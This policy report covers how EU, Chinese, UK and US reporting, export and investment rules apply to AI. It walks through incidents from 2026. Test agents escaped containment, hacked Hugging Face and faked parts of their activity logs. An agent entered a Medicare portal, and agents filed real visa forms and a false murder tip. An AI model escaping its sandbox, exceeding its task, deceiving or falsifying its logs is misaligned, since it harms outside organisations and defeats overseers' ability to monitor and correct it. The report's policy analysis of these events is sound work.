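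| China: technology export catalogue | Exporters | Transfer of a listed technology abroad | Before the transfer | In force; revised July 2025 |
| China: cyber incident measures | Operators of networks | Fairly serious cyber incident | 1 to 4 hours for most | In force since November 2025 |

### Incident reports in the EU and China

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country must put it into national law. Many missed the October 2024 deadline, and the Dutch law took effect only on 15 August 2026. It covers about 8,100 organisations as well as government bodies, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). They must all register, so the Dutch authorities know whom the law covers before anything goes wrong.

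For digital companies, an EU regulation defines which incidents are significant. Depending on the service, an outage of 20 or 30 minutes can be enough, as can a suspected malicious act that compromises data. A cloud provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such an incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours, followed by a final report within a month.

NIS2 does not list AI developers, but its preamble treats software delivered over the internet as a form of cloud computing, so a developer that sells access to a hosted model is probably covered. That developer would have to report the theft of its model's weights even if nobody got hurt, because the EU regulation counts a theft of trade secrets as a significant incident. California's SB 53 would not require a report in that case.

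The directive also covers incidents that are "capable of causing" severe disruption. The phrase refers to how much harm an incident could do, not to dangerous models, and there must first be an incident that compromises data or a service. As under CIRCIA, a successful test attack on a replica network would not count.

The European Commission's first draft of NIS2, in 2020, would have required organisations to report significant cyber threats as well as incidents. EU law defines a cyber threat to include any potential circumstance that could damage computer systems, so a developer that found its model could break into hospitals might have had to report that finding. The final directive made reports of threats and near misses voluntary.

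DORA imposes similar duties on financial firms. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious break-in or crosses at least two other thresholds, such as €100,000 in costs. If a bank uses an AI model to process payments and the model fails for three hours, the bank may have to report the failure to its regulator. The model's developer would not have to report it, although its contract with the bank would probably require it to help.

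Financial firms must also keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and give it to their regulators. Officials can use these registers to work out which banks depend on which AI developers, but not whether the models have dangerous abilities, because a contract for customer service looks much the same whether or not the model has them.

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's financial supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical, then inspect it and demand information. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors could use these powers to ask a designated company about its AI models, but the powers are meant to establish whether banks could keep working if the supplier failed. DORA also requires large banks to undergo realistic hacking tests, usually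 every three years, but these measure the bank's defenses rather than an AI model's ability to attack.

China has the shortest deadlines. Under measures that took effect on 1 November 2025, an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report a fairly serious incident to its supervising department and the police. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. An incident counts as fairly serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of at least a million people or causes direct losses of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

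A Chinese AI developer whose agent accidentally published two million customers' records would therefore have to report the leak that day. If the same developer found in a test that the agent could steal records from any hospital in the country, the measures would not require it to report the finding.

### Exports and takeovers

The EU's dual-use regulation controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its list covers some computers above set performance limits, but the late-2025 revision had no entry for AI models as such, and it does not appear to have gained one since. A French developer can therefore generally send a model's weights to a customer in Brazil without a licence, however capable the model is.

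One existing export-control entry, which covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, could apply to some AI systems. A developer that fine-tuned a model specifically for this purpose might need a licence. A general-purpose model would probably not need one, even if it were better at hacking, because nobody designed it specially for that. Because the entry depends on what the software is for, an exporter can classify a model without measuring how often its attacks succeed.

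The regulation also requires an exporter to notify the authorities if it is aware that a customer intends to use an unlisted item in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The authorities then decide whether to require a licence. This would cover a developer that knew a foreign buyer wanted its model for designing nerve agents. But the duty depends on knowing the buyer's intentions, so a developer whose tests showed that its model could design nerve agents would not have to report this if no such buyer had appeared.

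China's catalogue of restricted technologies has had entries for AI since August 2020. They include speech synthesis, interactive voice interfaces, automated exam marking and personalised content recommendation. The catalogue describes these mainly by listing techniques and does not set a level of performance, so a company needs permission to export a covered recommendation system however well it performs.

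Getting permission takes two steps. The exporter first applies to the commerce authorities, who have 30 working days to decide whether to issue a letter of intent. Only after receiving the letter can it hold substantive negotiations and sign a contract, after which it applies for the licence itself. The application gives officials details of the technology and the buyer. China added recommendation systems to the controls just after President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The change gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include the app's algorithm.

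The sale of a company can have the same effect as an export. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore and made an AI agent for general office tasks. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April, the state planning commission blocked the deal under separate powers over foreign investment. Beijing objected to Chinese technology and engineers passing to an American owner. The case had little to do with a frontier model crossing a threshold, since Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models.

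Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act, a buyer must notify the government before its share of a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, rises above 25, 50 or 75 per cent. A deal completed without approval is void. Regulations from 2021 cover an AI company only if it works on AI for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. In 2025 the government proposed revising these regulations.

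If an American fund buys 30 per cent of a small British firm whose software spots weeds in photographs of fields, it probably has to notify the government, because the software identifies objects. If the fund buys 24 per cent of a developer whose model can hack into banks, it does not have to notify the government, although the government could still examine the deal. The buyer fills in the notification form, and may never have tested the model.

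### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers introduced this bill in November 2025 to update cyber rules from 2018. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to look at the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Regulated organisations would have to report some incidents that threaten the security of their systems, even when those incidents do not interrupt a service. Cloud companies, IT service providers and data centres would also have to tell affected customers.

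Under the bill, the communications regulator Ofcom would regulate data centres as essential services. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, this would apply to data centres whose computers can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt supports roughly 780 chips. That is close to the 760 or so in the American chip rule of November 2026, apparently by coincidence. Data centres that meet the British threshold would have to report incidents, but their owners would not have to say what anyone trained there.

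It is less clear whether the bill covers AI developers. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of regulated digital services. According to their explanatory statement in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the amendment was meant to find out whether the bill's wording already included large language models. Regulators could also designate a company as a "critical supplier" if its failure would seriously disrupt essential services, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026). For an AI developer, that would depend on how much hospitals or power companies relied on its model, not on how dangerous the model was.

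Some members of Parliament wanted the bill to go further. In February 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed adding to the reporting clause whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if the harm had been prevented (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)). UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have given ministers last-resort powers in an AI emergency and required reports to consider "the capabilities for cyber-attacks by autonomous AI systems" and the development of so-called superintelligent AI. These reports would have examined the causes of emergencies in general, so they might not have included test results for any particular model. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a "kill switch" in the Lords, which the government resisted, arguing that Britain "cannot simply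 turn AI off".

The government then put forward its own AI clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's aim as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Further regulations and an industry consultation are to follow, so the bill alone will not settle what companies must disclose.

Commentators disagree about how much power the clause gives. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. She writes that the developer of a foreign model could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company used the model. In *Cyber security*, Miller describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or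 control" of an AI agent. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thinks this is too weak. The MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her.

Both are opinion pieces, and the regulations that could show who is right do not exist yet. If Smith is right, Britain could order a test and obtain the capability measurements that the other rules leave out, but only if officials decided to ask. Neither piece describes a duty on developers to report a worrying test result without being asked.

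Miller says that at his own company, an AI agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the defences stopped it. Under the bill, he says, a company would report such a near miss voluntarily, if at all. The government promised on 12 October to look at how companies could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Its next firm plan, announced on 3 December, would require medium and large businesses to report actual ransomware attacks (Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026)).

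British officials know a good deal about what frontier models can do, but they learn it from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with developers' cooperation. The institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Around the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and "quick to report incidents" (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He also offered them the institute's help with testing, which they can decline.

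## What did the reporting rules catch in the AI incidents of 2026?

Three times in mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI or Anthropic was testing did things nobody had asked for on other organisations' systems. They broke into the AI company Hugging Face, opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and filed visa applications with the US State Department. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its newest model had reached the company's own Critical level for hacking ability. No reporting law appears to have obliged either company to tell a government about any of this when it found out.

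### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sold to the public, and the other was a research model that it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives these dates:

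- Around 26 May: agents in training runs reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this.
- 27 June: a security alert led staff to a hacking test. The on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.
- 5 July: a second alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI shut the server down and resumed testing two days later.
- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
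- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the attack.
- 19–20 July: after a third alert, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face, the victim, went to the authorities first. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions affected companies, lawyers and outside experts, but no government.

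California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. Nobody had died or been hurt, so most of the law's categories did not apply.

It is less clear whether the incident fell under the deception category. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some had faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The law also requires that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and California could have decided that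 the faked logs did not. The office's spokesperson told Mission Local only that the law does not aim to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which is true but does not address the faked logs.

It is also hard to say when a reporting deadline would have started. Deadlines usually run from discovery, and OpenAI had warnings from May onwards. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to events from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start date as 7 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it offers little help in judging whether OpenAI should have reported the problem sooner.

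Hugging Face would probably have had to report the incident under CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents, if the law's rule had been in force and had covered the company. OpenAI might also have had to report, because the agents had disabled one of its servers on 4 July. That would have depended on whether an agent acts without lawful authority on its owner's network, which is unsettled. The EU's AI Act is unlikely to have covered the unreleased research model, and it would have required a report about GPT-5.6 Sol only if one of the serious harms listed in the Act had occurred.

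### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November show almost hour by hour what happened there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives their timeline in Australian time, which puts the breach early on 19 June (18 June in the United States).

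An OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then found a way into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, while reviewing old test and training runs. The company's review found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

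OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

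OpenAI's warning arrived 83 days after the breach. (TechRadar's figure of 84 seems to combine the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.) About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and 29 more before it wrote to anyone in Australia. The news took another nine days to get from a shared inbox to the prime minister's office, and no duty on OpenAI would have shortened that delay.

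Australia's data-breach law requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to notify the people affected by a breach, according to the privacy regulator's *Statement on MediSecure data breach* (OAIC, 2024). The law doesn't appear to have required a report here, because OpenAI had found no access to personal information. Even if it had, the duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which had not noticed the breach. An internal briefing for the responsible minister concluded that the incident had no regulatory implications, though the government has since been examining whether the hack broke any Australian law.

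Services Australia has itself often been slow to report data breaches. It reported 165 to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, including 117 that it reported at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

### The visa forms

Anthropic's agents sent the State Department one visa application in May and 19 in August. The applications were incomplete, so the department did not process them, and it says nobody compromised its systems. (PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the August batch in 2025, but MeriTalk (2026), citing *The New York Times*, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026.)

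Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead.

Anthropic discovered the applications in late September. It told the State Department on 8 October, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. The next day it contacted the White House's Super Intelligence Force and published a report covering several incidents. The task force issued its warning about delayed notification later that day.

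No existing rule on cyber incidents or AI safety seems to have required Anthropic to report the forms. The agents had not broken into anything, and nobody was hurt. Hoefer considers the episode a likely "control incident" under the federal key practices, but those practices are voluntary, and the agencies published them a week later.

Anthropic disclosed another incident at the same time. On 18 July, a Claude model came across a website collecting information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted an invented sighting near the scene. The site's spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October.

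### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. On 1 September, in a post called *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model to reach that threshold. Two days later, it began giving the model to selected customers.

This was a finding about a capability, so incident rules did not apply. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and chose when to announce the result. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments only because it was releasing the model.

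The July incident had already strongly hinted at the hacking ability of Astra's model family. In its technical report, OpenAI describes a separate test on 19 July in which agents regained control of its internal server using material left behind by earlier agents. Their model belonged to the same family as Astra, but OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages. Officials could have learned a good deal about the family's hacking ability from a detailed incident report at that point, six weeks before the Critical announcement. But they would have learned this only because the containment had failed.

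### How late the reports were

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government was told | Time from event to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by the victim | 5 days at most |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | More than 4 months for the first; 5 to 10 weeks for the rest |
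| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| Astra's Critical level | No event | By 1 September | 1 September, by public announcement | Not applicable |

As far as the public record shows, the developers made all these disclosures voluntarily, apart from the risk summary that SB 53 required for Astra's release. In the Medicare, visa and Philadelphia cases, the developers told a public body because it owned the website involved. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If a private company was affected, the developer may not have told any government.

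These cases are a small sample. TechRadar's columnist counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and believes the true number is above 80. About half of the 30 affected an outside party. Google was also slow, taking about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

There is no public sign that California has received any reports of critical safety incidents. Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, where developers and members of the public can file a report confidentially, gives no count. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The law requires Cal OES to publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents from 2027, which should make it clearer whether incidents are being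 reported.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' answer

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using its models to go through about 50 petabytes of records. Anthropic said it found the visa forms so late because it looked for the worst cases first. Its review began in July with hacking tests and only later extended to ordinary tasks on real websites. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic also describes the newer cases as having had "minimal real-world impact".

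These are decent explanations for slow detection, but a much weaker excuse for the 29 days OpenAI waited after recording the Medicare breach. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, which is how many cyber-incident rules already work. Anthropic had moved much faster in July, when it found that three of its hacking tests had reached real organisations. It says it identified the incidents on a Friday and notified those affected on the Monday.

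Delay can also destroy evidence. TechRadar's columnist points out that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. On that schedule, when OpenAI's email arrived, Services Australia would have had about a week left to check its logs of the breach.

Other critics think the companies should have noticed sooner. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, says it is still unclear what OpenAI knew about its agents before the Hugging Face attack, and when. In a follow-up letter about the July cases, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs from its tests. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, wants Anthropic to investigate the causes of the newer incidents more deeply, according to 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*.

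### Who was in a position to report

Most cyber rules require the victim to report. That works for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which detected it within days and could describe the damage, though it needed OpenAI to tell it whose agents were responsible. The same duty would have produced no report in the Medicare case, where Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. The State Department would also have had little reason to suspect an AI agent when it received a few incomplete forms.

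A reporting duty on developers would cover these quieter cases, because developers hold their agents' records. Suppose Australia had required developers to report within 72 hours of discovery, the deadline in New York's law. Counting from 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI wrote. But the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, and a company that never reviewed its records would never have had to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, and no reporting law had required that review. The monitoring duty that OpenAI has since proposed to California, as Engadget reported, would at least make developers more likely to discover incidents, which is when the deadline starts.

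## Why does no reporting rule ask whether AGI has been reached?

If OpenAI had been certain in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, no reporting rule would have required it to tell a government. Legislators rarely explain why they leave something out of a law, but four reasons are plausible. People disagree about what AGI is, and no test can settle whether a model qualifies. The agencies that receive reports would have little use for the answer, and the companies that would supply it could gain or lose money depending on what it was. The agencies' lack of use for the answer best explains the sector rules, since most of their drafters were not thinking about AI. The disputed definition and the lack of a test matter more for the newer AI laws.

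### Definitions that disagree

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A system must therefore do many kinds of work well and without constant direction.

Google DeepMind researchers proposed a graded definition of AGI in 2023. Their scale runs from "emerging" (as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A general system gets the grade it reaches on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The scale treats autonomy separately. The researchers classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging AGI", but it fell far short of AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because it could not do most paid jobs.

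Other definitions are narrower. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how soon an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", and noted that the company would not have to stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he also put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

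The table applies four definitions to GPT-6 Astra. The last one comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence.

| Definition | What it requires | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Probably not |
| DeepMind's "emerging AGI" | At least matching an unskilled person on most non-physical tasks | Almost certainly |
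| Fridman's question | Building a company worth $1 billion | Yes, if Huang was right about earlier models |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Not shown |

Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step workflows. People would make mistakes on the test too, but the score makes it hard to argue that Astra already outperforms them at most paid work.

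Congress has put AGI into a statute without defining it. Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), mentions artificial general intelligence four times, but its definitions clause covers "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", not AGI. A July 2025 Senate bill called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025).

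The missing definition does little harm, because the committee's job is to study and plan, and no company has to give it information. It has to forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and form a policy for military use of systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The Deputy Secretary of Defense must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

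Two bills define "artificial superintelligence" instead. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a system must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals in open-ended environments.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
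- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* requires much less. A system counts as superintelligent if it matches people across "a broad range" of domains or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A model that matched people at law, medicine and programming but couldn't improve itself would probably qualify under this bill but not under Hawley and Blumenthal's.

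### One model, two scores

Even if people agreed on a definition of AGI, they would still need a way to test for it. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, but when the test came out in spring 2026 the best AI models scored below 1 per cent. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described the test as an early warning.

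On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. They came from two harnesses, a harness being the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it remembers. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

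| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness affected Astra's performance more than changing the reasoning setting. With reasoning off, Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the usual set-up understated its models. The company found it puzzling that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve long-standing mathematical problems but still do badly at the benchmark's puzzles. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9 per cent score and claims that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but makes no formal claim of AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch. He predicted that people would later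 date AGI to about that time and added, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them in the Standard harness, where Astra earned less than two-thirds of the available score.

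In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AGI, was fairly impressed by the model and called it a genuine advance by several accounts, but said its success on the benchmark did not prove it was AGI. He thought the key question was how robust its abilities were, and he expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks. He wanted to see it try ten tasks from a bet he made in 2024 with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them.

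None of the three disputed the scores, but they disagreed about what the scores show, which is harder for a legal rule to deal with. If a statute had required developers to report any model that scored 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been reportable in one harness and not in the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level, so the same statute might have required Anthropic to report the model because of another company's software.

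The higher score is probably more relevant to a rule about danger, because a capable attacker would use the best set-up available. A law would still need to specify whose figures count. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back.

### What would an agency do with the answer?

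A report is most useful when the recipient can act on it. If a hospital reports a break-in to its network, CISA can warn others that use the same software. If an exporter names a suspicious buyer, BIS can refuse the licence. If a developer reported that it had reached AGI, CISA would still not know which systems to protect, and BIS would still not know which shipment to stop.

General ability is also a poor guide to particular dangers. A narrow model that designs viruses could be extremely dangerous even if it could do little else. An AGI that was only as good at hacking as the average programmer might worry a power company less than Astra does. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities because the model had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the company did not have to decide first whether Astra was AGI. The released version refuses, for example, to write working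 demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw.

This explanation fits the sector rules well, but it fits general AI laws less well because they already deal with broad abilities. The EU's AI Act comes closest to testing for a general status, but it compares a model with the most advanced models rather than with people. A regulator can make that comparison, at least roughly, without settling what human intelligence is.

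### Who gains from a declaration?

On 6 September, Huang announced that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra, which he said OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim, and Huang plainly had one. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus also complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

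A company selling shares can also benefit from using the word "AGI". When OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially to go public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, separately promised everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", according to Fortune (2026).

If declaring AGI brought audits or a ban, companies would have the opposite incentive, to delay. A developer could adopt a stricter definition or not run the deciding test. It might not have to lie, because there are many respectable definitions. An official would find it hard to prove that the company had declared too early or too late.

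Incentives are probably the weakest explanation for why no rule exists. Governments rely on self-reporting in many areas where people have reasons to cheat, such as tax, and audit the reports. A law could also take the decision away from the developer, as Microsoft did in its contract with OpenAI.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, an AGI determination could have had legal effect under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. At first, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI and thereby reduce Microsoft's rights, as TechRadar explains. According to a summary of an article by the journalist Jeremy Kahn, the contract defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits, which is an unusual measure of intelligence but easier to check than most.

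In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The table compares those terms (Microsoft, 2025; TechRepublic, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*) with the ones OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
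| OpenAI's share of revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Cloud services | Azure alone for OpenAI's API until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any provider |

On 27 February 2026, the two companies said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were still unchanged, according to a history of the clause by the programmer Simon Willison. In April, they agreed that revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and their announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Field (2026) concludes in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that the AGI agreement has ended, and she is probably right. However, the full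 contract is not public and the announcement does not cover research methods, so part of the clause could still apply to them.

Neither company appears to have announced a declaration of AGI or a ruling by the panel while the clause was in force. If the October terms had still applied in September, a declaration about Astra could have ended OpenAI's revenue payments. The panel would then have had to decide whether Astra, which had two very different scores on one test, met an unpublished definition.

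Microsoft and OpenAI could define AGI however they liked and had a great deal of money at stake, and they ended up preferring dates to an AGI trigger. They may have had other reasons, since OpenAI also wanted to sell through other cloud companies. But OpenAI said the changes were meant to provide certainty, and an AGI trigger is particularly uncertain.

### What a company must tell its shareholders

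A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks of buying them. In Anthropic's public filing of 26 October 2026, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts that section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

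The filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and of models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people. It also warns that AI could advance beyond Anthropic's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the filing plays down the danger. By his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly, while the core business plan is for AI to improve AI. The warnings he and the news reports describe are about what might happen, not about a particular model's test results.

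A listed company must report certain events, such as bankruptcy or a change of auditor, within four business days, but reaching AGI is not one of them. For anything else, the usual test is whether the fact is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Even if a fact is material, the company can often stay silent until its next regular report, as long as its silence does not make its other statements misleading.

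Suppose a listed developer's staff conclude on 1 March that an internal model is AGI. The company would not automatically have to announce this the next day, but if its chief executive told investors on 15 March that AGI was years away, shareholders might have grounds to sue. American courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A developer whose agents have broken into other companies could therefore mislead investors by warning only that such break-ins might happen.

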